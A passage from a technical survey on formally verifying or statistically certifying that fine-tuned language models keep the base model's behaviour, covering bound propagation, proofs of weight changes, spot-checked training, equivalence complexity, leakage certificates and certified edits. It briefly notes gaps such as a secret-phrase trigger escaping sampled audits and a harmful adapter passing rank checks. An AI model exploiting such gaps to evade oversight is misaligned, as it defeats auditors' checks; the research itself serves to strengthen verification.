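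VeryDiff's memory-saving method doesn't help, because it drops only the generators of inputs that can't vary, and nearly all the generators here represent approximation errors. Splitting the input region doesn't help either, because the region has 409,600 dimensions. Linear bound propagation can store much less by working backwards to the input from each number being bounded, but it would have to do this for about 1.4 million feed-forward units in every layer, which would take too long.

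### Merging generators

Generator reduction replaces many generators with fewer that enclose them. The simplest version puts a box around the generators it removes. For each number the zonotope describes, it sums the absolute values of the removed coefficients and makes the total the coefficient of one new generator that affects only that number. The box contains everything the removed generators could produce, so the method remains sound. If a verifier kept 4,096 of Llama's generators and boxed the rest, the matrix would shrink to 6.7 gigabytes, plus 409,600 numbers for the box.

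The box keeps the range of each number but loses the dependencies between numbers, which loosens the bounds after the next affine map. If two entries of the difference both contain 0.01e₅ before the reduction and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the two terms cancel. After the reduction, the entries contain 0.01f₁ and 0.01f₂ instead, where f₁ and f₂ vary independently, so the subtraction leaves an error of up to 0.02.

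In a wide layer the loss can be much greater. Suppose a generator has the coefficient 0.01 in all 4,096 entries of a token's vector, and the next layer multiplies these entries by weights of size 0.01 with random signs. Most of the products cancel, so the generator typically contributes about 0.0064 to the result. After boxing, it contributes 0.41, or 64 times as much. A verifier that boxes generators in all 32 layers risks such a loss in each layer. Zhang and colleagues lost precision in a similar way by truncating GPT-2's slope matrix.

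A differential zonotope is partly protected from this. If the two models are identical, all its coefficients are zero, so the box around them is also zero and the bound on the difference stays exact. If the update is small, the boxes in the differential zonotope start out small too. The zonotopes of the two separate models are not protected, because their coefficients reflect the full range of the activations. Boxing them loosens the ranges that the weight change multiplies and lowers the proven minimum for the scale in each normalization, and a small update reduces neither loss.

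Reducing the number of generators also weakens proofs about which token the model will choose. VeryDiff's linear program relies on generators shared by all three zonotopes. A verifier that replaces a shared generator has to replace it in all three, and the new box generators no longer capture how the difference depends on the base model's outputs. Keeping the generators that most affect the difference would limit this loss, but the verifier would have to estimate their effect through all the later layers.

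### Multiplying norms instead

A method that needs much less computation stores one number for each token and layer, an upper bound on the length of the difference vector. A change to a weight matrix adds at most the spectral norm of the change times the length of the matrix's input. The method then multiplies this amount by the growth factors of the later layers. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer and the bound is sound, but for a model like Llama it is vacuous, meaning that it would hold for any two models of the same shape.

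The bound already becomes uninformative in the first attention layer. Llama's normalization limits each token vector to a length of √4,096 = 64, before a learned scaling assumed here to be 1. If the change in the query matrix has a spectral norm of 0.1, a query can change by up to 6.4. If the head's key matrix has a spectral norm of 1, the keys are up to 64 long. A score can therefore change by up to 6.4 × 64 / √128, or about 36. The tanh bound for softmax then allows practically all of the attention weight to move between any tokens, which is true of any two attention heads. To keep the proven score change below 0.1, the spectral norm of the change in the query matrix would have to be below about 0.0003.

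If the value change has a spectral norm of 0.1, a value can also change by up to 6.4. If the rest of the layer passes on a difference of that size and each of the 31 later layers multiplies it by 1.5, the bound reaches about 1.8 million. But after the final normalization, any two vectors are at most 128 apart, whichever models they come from.

A factor of 1.5 also requires a good lower bound on every normalization scale. Without one, each normalization might enlarge a difference 316-fold, as in the previous section's example. Even if the attention and feed-forward parts enlarged nothing themselves, their 64 normalizations would increase the bound by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁰.

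Much of the excess arises because the method uses the worst-case direction at every matrix. Suppose one matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the method allows for a fourfold increase, but together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length. The method also doesn't account for cancellation across a residual connection. Neither problem depends on the adapter's rank, and neither does the growth in the 31 layers after the first.

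### Proofs about the weight change itself

Some methods work on large models, or need compute that grows slowly enough with model size to be used on them. They prove properties of the weights, the training run or the software, but none of them bounds how much the two models' outputs differ.

In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) developed the cryptographic proofs mentioned earlier, which show that a weight change has a limited norm, rank or number of changed entries. The developer of the base model publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the updated weights together with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify that the change stays within the limit without learning anything else.

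The rank proof treats each weight matrix as a polynomial in two variables, with the weights as coefficients. If the change has rank r, its polynomial is a sum of r products, each of a polynomial in the first variable and one in the second. The auditor checks this equation at a random point. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. In the proof that a change has many zeros, the auditor draws a random multiplier for each weight and tests whether the claimed changes account for the whole difference between the two models' weighted sums.

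For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, the rank proof is 2.2 kilobytes, and the prototype took 29 seconds to produce it and 0.02 milliseconds to check it. At this speed, proofs for Llama's 32 query and 32 value matrices would take about 20 minutes. These times come from code that simulates the main cryptographic component, so a real system may be slower. On GPT-2 small with a rank-8 adapter, the proofs for all parts of the model totaled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the raw weight change.

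The rank check is exact, so it should fail if an engineer merges an adapter into the weights and rounds the result to 16 bits. The rounding errors form a high-rank matrix. To pass the check, the fine-tuner would have to commit to the unrounded sum.

The norm proof looks weaker than Shang and colleagues claim. It multiplies the weight change by random signs and sums the results, repeating this 40 times, and the auditor accepts if every sum lies below a threshold. At the paper's failure rate of 0.005, the published formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted norm ε. If a change has a norm of 1.5ε and is spread over many weights, a single sum exceeds this threshold only about once in 300 attempts, so 40 sums would detect the change about 13 per cent of the time. They reliably detect only changes with a norm of nearly 3ε or more. The paper nevertheless reports 498 rejections in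 500 trials, perhaps because the prototype used a stricter threshold. The proof sketch also treats an upper bound on the probability of a large sum as a lower bound.

Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't limit the model's behaviour. A rank-16 change can be of any size, and the adapters that Pandey and colleagues trained would satisfy a rank-16 policy, including one trained on harmful data that raised the average success rate of attacks from 18.8 to 61.7 per cent. A norm limit ε does limit the output change, to Lε, where L measures how strongly the outputs can react to changes in the weights. Shang and colleagues say this bound may be conservative. For Llama, the growth calculation above suggests that any L obtained by multiplying norms would be too large to be useful.

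They also prove that short proofs require structure in the update. If the only restriction is that an update may change up to a fixed share of the weights, say 10 per cent, then the length of any non-interactive proof whose guarantee doesn't rest on cryptographic assumptions must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

### Checking the fine-tuning run

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for proving that a fine-tuner carried out the computation correctly, while keeping the data and weights secret. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, whose method follows, call this system VeriLoRA. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the updates to A and B. The system verifies matrix multiplications by checking polynomials at random points. Softmax and the activation functions don't fit this form, so the prover shows that the values involved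 appear in a public table. Liao and colleagues tested the system on open models with up to 13 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 8B has.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 15 minutes of overhead for generating a single token with a 13-billion-parameter model, with no training involved. The paper's system, AFTUNE, replaces the full proof with spot checks. It is designed for clients who send data and settings to a cloud provider and never see the model.

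The provider trains at full speed on its normal hardware. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. At the edges of each block, the provider stores the activations, gradients, weights and optimizer states, and sends the client a hash of them (a short code that would change if the data did). Afterwards the client picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, recomputes each one and compares the result with the stored values, allowing for rounding. Because a block contains only part of the model, it fits in the limited protected memory.

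The guarantee depends on how much a cheating provider alters. If 1 per cent of the blocks are wrong, 100 random checks find at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and 300 checks find one 95 per cent of the time. If only one block in 10,000 is wrong, 100 checks find it about 1 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that the protected hardware is secure.

Both systems establish where the updated model came from. In AFTUNE's setting, this rules out a provider that secretly trains on other data or skips the training. The agreed data can still change the model in unwanted ways, since a faithful run on bad data passes every check.

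### Checking the software

The same weights can also give different answers in different programs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* presents a tool, Emerge, that compares a model's computations in Transformers, a widely used reference library, with those in vLLM, a library built for speed. In the paper's GPT-2 example, one library stores a weight matrix transposed, and one uses a single fused operation where the other takes several steps.

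Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate results with matching values. Each match suggests a rule, for example that one operation with a transposed matrix gives the same result as another without it. Emerge checks the rule with a logic solver where possible and with random tests otherwise. It then uses the rule to match larger parts of the two computations until it reaches the outputs. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed.

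Someone deploying the Llama adapter could use such a check to make sure that the serving software computes the same function as the training software. The check can't compare the base model with the updated one, because Emerge treats two stored values as a possible match if they agree to within 0.01, and it can treat matching weight matrices as equal without further proof. If an update changes every entry by 0.001, as in the earlier example, Emerge might treat the old and new weights as equal and report two different models as equivalent.

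## Updates meant to change behaviour: RLHF and the property to prove

Llama's size made the LoRA adapter hard to verify. RLHF adds a difficulty that more computing power wouldn't remove, because it is meant to change what a model writes. Suppose a base model answers requests for malware, and its developers train it with RLHF to refuse them. A proof of epsilon-equivalence with a small ε on all prompts would show that the training had failed. Delta-Top-1 equivalence is also the wrong property, since the base model may have been confident in the answers that the developers wanted to remove.

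RLHF may also change every weight, and the weight change need not have low rank. Such an update would exceed the limit on the number of changed entries and could exceed the limit on rank, two of the three limits that *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* covers. It could still meet the third, a limit on the norm, but the resulting limit on the outputs would probably be too loose to be useful, as with the LoRA adapter.

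Anyone who wants a guarantee about an update meant to change behaviour has to choose which prompts the guarantee covers, which part of the output it compares, and which changes it permits.

### Which prompts to cover

Bound propagation needs a continuous input region. For language models, researchers usually take a ball or box around the embedding vectors of one prompt. The idea comes from image classifiers, where a small change to the pixels gives another picture. In text, only the vectors in the embedding table correspond to tokens. The regions that Zhang and colleagues used for GPT-2 each contain a single text, and comparing two models on one text only requires running both. To reach the nearest other token, a region would have to be 14 to 33 times as wide, and almost every point in it would still correspond to no text.

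A region can instead consist of real texts, defined by a list of the tokens allowed at each position, such as synonyms or names. Ten positions with five options each give about 9.8 million prompts. At 1,000 prompts per second, each model can process them all in under three hours, and the results settle the question for every prompt in the region. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a finite region of this kind, with 1,280 prompts, to verify a small circuit that closes quotation marks. With twenty positions, the same computation would take about 3,000 years. At that size, a verifier has to enclose the options at each position in one continuous set, which again includes points that don't correspond to any text.

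Most people would want a guarantee that covers all prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every prompt, since the last one could be the only one that violates the property. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that can inspect the weights, so the next question is how hard the problem is with full access to the model.

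### How hard it is to compare two transformers

Most known results concern a simpler problem than equivalence. The problem is to decide whether a transformer that reads a text and answers yes or no ever answers yes. Equivalence is at least as hard, because checking whether the transformer is equivalent to a model that always answers no also solves the simpler problem.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that this problem is undecidable for one class of transformers, so no algorithm, however long it runs, answers it correctly for every model in the class. These models use hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the tokens with the highest score. A small ReLU network processes the scores, and each token's vector includes its position and the sum of all positions up to it. The result holds even if the number of bits per value grows only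 with the logarithm of the text's length.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for a much simpler model with softmax attention. It has two attention layers with one head each, no information about position, and no masking, so every token attends to every other. Such a transformer can count tokens and test polynomial equations on the counts. For example, it could accept a text only if the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, as with three a's and two b's. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text therefore means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation. The proof needs numbers whose precision can grow with the length of the text.

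Real computers use a fixed number of bits per value, which makes the problem decidable but very hard. The table gives the model class for each result. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory.

| Model class | Precision | Text length | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
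| Hardmax attention, ReLU network on the scores, position sums | Exact or logarithmic | Unlimited | Does any text get a yes? | Undecidable |
| Softmax attention, two layers, no positions, no masking | Not fixed | Unlimited | Does any text get a yes? | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes the first row's | As in the first row | At most n tokens | Does any text get a yes? | NP-complete if running time counts against n, NEXPTIME-complete if it counts against the digits of n |
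| Softmax or hardmax attention, periodic positional codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Does any text get a yes? | In NEXPTIME |
| Arbitrary positional codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Does any text get a yes? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard attention, ReLU layers, positions only through masks | Exact or fixed | Unlimited | Do two models accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last row, from *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), is the only one directly about equivalence. In unique-hard attention, each token attends only to the token with the highest score, or to the leftmost or rightmost of these if several tie. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem in less than doubly exponential time.

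The difficulty arises because a transformer can check that a text lists binary numbers in the right order. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to build models whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6. Two models can therefore agree on every text of practical length and still not be equivalent.

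Equivalence is easier to decide when text length is limited. For the hardmax class in the first row, equivalence on texts of at most n tokens is coNP-complete if running time is measured as a function of n, the same complexity as for ReLU networks. As with those networks, these are only worst-case results. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and might be easier to verify. They leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers, which are closer to real models, can describe such long texts.

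### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model with known algorithms for testing equivalence. A weighted automaton has a finite set of states and a number on every transition between them. To compute its output for a text, one multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the text and adds up the products.

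Their reduction has two steps. The first rewrites softmax attention as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time. It stores the running average f of the values and the logarithm g of the sum of exp(score) so far. A new token with score s and value v changes the average to

σ(s − g) v + (1 − σ(s − g)) f,

where σ is the sigmoid. After the last token, f equals the attention output. The published construction then divides f by the sum of exponentials, which is a mistake because the average is already normalized, but leaving out this division fixes it. The recurrence also needs the last token's query from the start, so every position in a text needs its own run.

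The second step builds a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length θ. Each entry is the model's output for the beginning and ending joined. If the table has low rank, a standard method turns it into an automaton with few states that reproduces the outputs for texts of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the second step uses a low-rank approximation, and the error depends on what the approximation discards.

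The reduction covers only a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward part, residual connection or normalization. The table grows exponentially with θ. With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, and would take about 25 million terabytes to store in 32-bit numbers. Agarwal and colleagues haven't implemented the method on real transformers, and they think the exponential growth is a deeper obstacle than a flaw in their construction. They also give a test that compares samples from a black-box model with a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with θ.

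Even if the reduction took less compute, approximating each transformer with its own automaton would introduce two errors that needn't cancel when the models are compared, just as the errors of two separate zonotopes don't.

### Which part of the output to compare

Differential verification analyses the two models in lock step, starting from identical inputs. In text generation, the inputs are guaranteed to be identical only for the first new token, because each model then adds its own token to its context. If the tokens match, the analysis can be repeated for the next one, but if one model begins its answer with "Yes" and the other with "No", the contexts differ by the distance between those two tokens' embeddings.

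This jump doesn't shrink with the size of the update. Two models with almost identical weights can still choose different tokens when the top two are nearly tied, and the verifier must then compare their outputs on two different texts. Those outputs can differ a lot even if the weights are identical, so a bound for the next token doesn't extend to the rest of the answer.

To extend a next-token guarantee to whole answers, a proof would have to cover every context the models can reach. Suppose the two next-token distributions differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 in every context. The models can then sample with shared random draws so that each new token agrees with probability at least 0.999, provided all the earlier ones did. Answers of 256 tokens would therefore agree completely with probability at least 77 per cent. But the contexts include anything the models might write,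 so the proof again faces the problem of covering all prompts.

Rounding can make generated text diverge even without an update. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Servers usually process several prompts in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of these operations. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from a different context.

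Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured this on 2,000 chat prompts. They generated answers of up to 256 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, then repeated the run with the same model in batches of 16 prompts instead of 32. The text changed in 82.8 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 32.0 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model judged that the substance had changed in 21.4 per cent of Qwen's answers and 11.4 per cent of Llama's. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove the two copies equivalent, yet users would see different answers. For the same reason, Bergsträßer and colleagues limit their claims about fixed precision to computations with a fixed order of operations.

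Next-token proofs therefore suit tasks in which one token determines the answer, such as multiple-choice questions. On a set of 2,000 questions, Usama and Qadir found that the next-token choice matched the model's free-form answer in 90 to 96 per cent of the answers they could parse.

### Which changes to permit

One way to permit intended changes is to require agreement in one direction only. For example, the updated model might have to refuse whatever the base model refuses, but be free to refuse more. A differential verifier could try to prove this by bounding how far the update lowers the output for a refusal relative to the output for an answer. This has the same problem as Top-1 equivalence, because on prompts where the base model barely refuses, even a small drop could reverse the decision.

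Another way is to permit changes only on certain subjects, but "medical question" and "harmful request" have no exact mathematical definition, so a verifier can't take them as input regions. Nearly all prompts also fall outside any such subject, and the verifier would have to cover all of them to show that behaviour there hasn't changed.

Usama and Qadir avoid both difficulties by testing on sampled inputs. Before training, the developer declares the inputs on which the update may change decisions, which they call a declared change envelope. This can be a rule, a description that a fixed judge model applies, or a numerical score with a threshold. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, so nobody can redraw the envelope afterwards. After training, the operator runs both models on real inputs and compares their decisions. Leakage is

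λ = P(the decision changes, given that the input is outside the envelope).

They also report containment, the share of all changed decisions that lie inside the envelope. An envelope that covers every input has zero leakage by definition, so low leakage means little unless the developer also reports the share of inputs the envelope covers.

Regulators already accept some changes that developers declare in advance. The EU's AI Act requires no new conformity assessment for changes that the original assessment covered, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications. Both arrangements assume that someone can show where an update changed behaviour.

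A limit on the total share of changed decisions can't show that an update changed decisions only inside its envelope. In one of Usama and Qadir's tests, the envelope covered 8.9 per cent of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions inside it. Those changes alone make up 2.1 per cent of all decisions, so a test that allowed no more than 2 per cent would reject the update even if no decision outside the envelope changed.

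Accuracy isn't a good substitute either, because changes from right to wrong can cancel changes from wrong to right. This happens even with updates that aim to preserve behaviour. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals across 1,707 model-task combinations. The share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models answered different questions correctly.

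### Which decisions an update can change

A decision's margin is the gap between the log-probabilities of the base model's two best options. An update that changes no option's log-probability by more than δ can change only decisions whose margin is at most 2δ, as with the classifiers that VeryDiff compares. A shift common to all options doesn't count towards δ.

This explains why small updates mostly change fragile decisions. After training on medical or legal questions, models changed 50 to 60 per cent of their near ties outside the envelope, but only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of decisions with a margin above 8.

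A related bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the base model's probabilities, p′ the updated model's, and g the gap between the base model's two most likely options. If the decision changes, then

KL(p‖p′) ≥ g²/2.

For instance, if the base model gives its two most likely options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, an update can change the choice only if it produces a KL divergence of at least 0.125 on that question.

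### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main test set has 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. A model's decision is the option letter it gives the highest probability. The medical and legal updates each trained a model on questions from one field, and the policy update taught it to file science and technology news under business.

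Some updates used LoRA and others used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The training methods also included DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. None of these runs was RLHF in the full sense, because they rewarded a fixed target answer instead of one that people preferred. The results are therefore relevant to RLHF's training methods but don't measure the effect of human feedback.

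The table shows one LoRA run for each update. All figures are percentages. Anchoring is a change to the training objective, explained below.

| Base model | Update | Questions inside envelope | Decisions changed inside | Leakage | Containment | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 18.4 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 33.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Legal | 11.1 | 24.2 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 2.2 |
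| Qwen2.5-7B | Policy | 8.9 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 18.4 | 23.8 | 15.9 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Legal | 11.1 | 35.9 | 15.6 | 22.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Policy | 8.9 | 25.4 | 30.5 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Across these kinds of updates, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions were inside the envelope. Rounding explains little of the leakage, because rerunning the base model with other batches changed less than 1 per cent of its decisions. For the medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the envelope changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though 7 to 13 per cent of the decisions there switched between right and wrong.

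The policy update leaked so much partly because the models learned to favour the letter C. In the training data, business was always option C, and science and technology always option D. Of the decisions that changed outside news classification, 82 to 84 per cent moved to C, whatever C meant in that question. Shuffling the options during training lowered leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 11.4 per cent on Llama.

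Leakage with DPO was between 9.0 and 34.1 per cent. With full fine-tuning it was higher at higher learning rates, reaching 71.0 per cent for the policy update on Llama. GRPO leaked less than LoRA training on fixed answers in all eight matched comparisons, but its leakage was still between 5.0 and 27.3 per cent. Leakage from the medical update fell slightly as the Qwen models grew, to about 7 per cent at 72 billion parameters, while leakage from the policy update didn't fall steadily with size and was 14 to 15 per cent at 72 billion.

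A description of an update's subject predicts its leaks poorly. A judge model's rating of how well a question fitted the declared subject predicted the changed decisions outside the envelope no better than chance. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better, but a developer using it to declare leaks in advance would still have had to declare 19 to 40 per cent of all questions to keep leakage at 5 per cent.

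The KL divergence between the two models on questions outside the envelope tracked leakage much more closely. Across 256 trained variants, its average had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. Variants with about the same average divergence still leaked between 1.4 and 5.2 per cent, but the divergence can be computed without knowing any correct answers.

### Anchoring the updated model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence on the training prompts. The developer wants the model to change on those prompts, and the penalty doesn't directly control its behaviour on others. Usama and Qadir made the penalty 25 times as strong in GRPO. In one set of runs, this cut leakage to between 2.1 and 8.3 per cent, but the policy update achieved only 52 to 60 per cent of its intended change. In a second set,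 the update kept the intended change, but its leakage was 6.8 per cent on Qwen and 24.4 per cent on Llama.

Anchoring applies the penalty to other prompts. During training, the developer also shows the model unlabelled questions from ordinary use and penalizes the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the base model's. This preserved the large policy change and cut leakage to the levels in the table. For GRPO, leakage fell to between 1.2 and 4.3 per cent. Full fine-tuning also needed a small learning rate, which together with anchoring brought leakage to between 1.6 and 2.9 per cent.

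The anchoring prompts must resemble the questions on which the developer wants to preserve behaviour. Multiple-choice questions from other datasets worked almost as well as those from the same collection, but with ordinary chat text leakage was still between 8.4 and 30.0 per cent. Anchoring also suppresses beneficial changes, because the leakage measure includes them. On Qwen, the medical update improved accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 percentage points without anchoring and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with it.

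All six LoRA updates in the table could be certified at 5 per cent leakage, but only with anchoring. Certification took 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions in the main audit. Anchored updates of Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, failed the test in most repetitions.

### Answers longer than one letter

The certificates work less well as the answers grow longer. The table below gives the percentage of answers outside the declared subject that changed when the base model was rerun with different batches, and when it was updated with LoRA training, for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

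| What Usama and Qadir compared | Base model run again | Updated without anchoring | Updated with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.7–0.9 | 9.5–30.5 | 1.6–5.2 |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2–0.5 | 9.1–35.2 | 1.6–3.4 |
| Final number in a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8 | 8.0–16.1 | 4.1–12.5 |
| Substance of a short factual answer | 4.6–5.2 | 31–61 | 9.8–26.4 |
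| Substance of a chat answer | 11.4–21.4 | 40.3–51.3 | 23.3–35.5 |

On chat prompts, no update could be certified at 5 or even 10 per cent. The unchanged base model couldn't be either, because changing the batches alone altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of its answers. Adding a tiny random change to the weights altered 23 to 28 per cent, about as many as the anchored updates on Qwen. A language model judged whether two answers had the same substance, and Usama and Qadir didn't check its judgements against people's.

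Leakage also depends on the kind of answer. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics by 8.1 points. It changed 3.4 per cent of the model's multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics, but 36.3 per cent of its short factual answers. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced the change in factual answers to 29.4 per cent, and adding factual questions to the anchors reduced it to 12.3 per cent.

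Certifying chat answers would need software that gives the same result however inputs are batched, a way to reduce each answer to a decision, or a certificate that counts only the changes beyond those a tiny perturbation would cause.

### What sampling gives up and gains

A proof covers every input in its region, while a sampled certificate only bounds an average over the inputs that people send. At 5 per cent leakage, up to 50,000 of every million decisions outside the envelope may change. The certificate doesn't identify them, and it has a small chance of being wrong. If an update changes the model's behaviour only after a secret phrase that never occurs in the sample, the audit will miss it.

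An average can also hide a group of inputs on which nearly everything changed. In one test, Usama and Qadir taught models 400 false facts and anchored them. Total leakage was 5.3 per cent on Qwen and 7.3 per cent on Llama, but the models changed about 90 per cent of their answers to questions about related entities. Operators can certify important groups separately, but only if they identify them beforehand. If the inputs change after the audit, the certificate may no longer apply.

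In return, sampling works at sizes that current proof methods can't handle. For the anchored 72-billion-parameter models, 375 to 1,200 questions were enough to certify 5 per cent leakage. Sampling needs no bounds on activations or normalization scales and no match between the neurons of the two models. The test also runs the deployed software, so its result includes rounding errors, which existing equivalence proofs leave out. It permits any change inside the envelope, so a useful update can pass.

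Sampled certificates also add up over successive updates, so the share of inputs that lie outside every envelope and end up with a different decision is at most the sum of the individual leakages. Usama and Qadir applied four updates to each main model. Without anchoring, 19.0 per cent of inputs on Qwen and 41.1 per cent on Llama had changed in this way by the end, compared with 4.3 and 5.8 per cent with anchoring. If leakage is 5 per cent per update, the guaranteed limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates, so a developer who updates a model every month would have no guarantee left after 20 months.

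## Proofs about one component: certified edits and extracted circuits

Sampled certificates don't cover every input. Some researchers instead keep the formal proof but limit it to part of a model, such as a few attention heads or the last layer. Such a proof is useful for the whole model only if it covers the activations that real prompts produce and the rest of the model can't undo the proven property.

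### Proving that an edit removed a skill

To remove an unwanted ability, researchers often switch off or shift a few components and then test the edited model on held-out prompts. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove the effect of an edit for every input in a region. Their models have one output per skill, and a positive output means the skill is active. Skill A is absent if output A is zero or negative everywhere in a region where it was positive before the edit. Skill B is preserved if output B stays positive wherever it should be, and zero or negative wherever it should not. The certified radius is how far the region can grow in every direction before the claim fails.

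Suppose output A is 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2, for x between 0.6 and 1. Ablation switches the neuron off, which leaves −0.2 for every input, so the skill is absent. Steering adds a constant to the neuron's input. Subtracting 0.3 leaves output A positive for x above 0.85, and removing the skill from the whole region requires subtracting at least 0.45.

In practice, steering shifts many neurons at once, including some that other skills need. In a toy network, a steering strength of 4 lowered skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908, and a strength of 16 lowered it to 0.0656. Ablation left the radius unchanged. In a small transformer, no steering strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

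Uddin and colleagues use two verifiers, Z3 and CROWN. Z3, a general logic solver, works with exact fractions and splits each ReLU into its on and off cases. It searches for an input that violates the claim, and if none exists, the claim holds. To cover every text at once, it searches over inputs in which each position holds any weighted mixture of the embedding vectors, plus some noise. These inputs include all real texts and much else, so the proof is sound. Z3 can't handle softmax or layer normalization exactly, so the researchers use CROWN for a standard transformer.

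| Model | Verifier | Radius for removing A | Radius for preserving B | B's radius before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, 2 inputs, 16 neurons | Z3 | at least 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| ReLU network, 3 inputs, layers of 12 and 8 | Z3 | at least 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
| Transformer with threshold gates, width 8, 2 heads | Z3 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Transformer that adds numbers, width 8, 2 heads | Z3 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.002 | – |
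| Softmax transformer, width 64, 2 layers, 4 heads | CROWN | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 | – |

The radii in the first two rows are for inputs between 0 and 1 and the others are for embedding vectors, so the two groups aren't comparable. The softmax transformer has two figures, one for each of the two claims that make up preservation.

In the threshold-gate transformer, the edited component is one attention head and three feed-forward neurons. Switching off the attention heads alone, or the feed-forward part alone, leaves skill A active. Uddin and colleagues found no such separable component in the softmax transformer, so they cut off attention at particular positions instead. Attacks on that model first succeeded at a radius of 0.03 for removal and at radii of 0.05 and 0.1 for preservation, three to ten times the certified radii. The looseness of CROWN's bounds may account for part of this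 gap.

The exact method works only on very small models. With embedding noise, Z3 took 230 seconds on a one-head transformer of width 8 that reads six tokens. At width 12 it exceeded its five-minute limit.

### What tests can miss

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure can certify removal by only querying the edited model at finitely many points. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap, and three ReLU neurons can form a narrow peak that is nonzero only inside it. The edited network then passes every test but keeps the skill in the gap. The researchers built a two-input network that passed the test at all 40,401 points of a grid, but Z3 found an input in a band 0.0006 wide where skill A was still active.

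Ordinary training can produce the same failure. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, three passed tests on a full grid and at 1,000 random points, but Z3 found a surviving input in each. The surviving regions covered less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. The theorem doesn't apply to random testing, but random tests would almost certainly miss a region that small.

An output can also stay below zero while still depending on the input that the edit was meant to hide. To measure this, the researchers encode the edited network twice, on inputs that differ only in the forbidden part, and bound the gap between the outputs. In one toy network, ablation reduced this gap from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, whose neurons serve both skills, the gap fell only from 63 to 10 even though removal was proven, so a later update that raised the output by a constant could bring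 back part of the removed skill. On the threshold-gate transformer, the gap was exactly zero.

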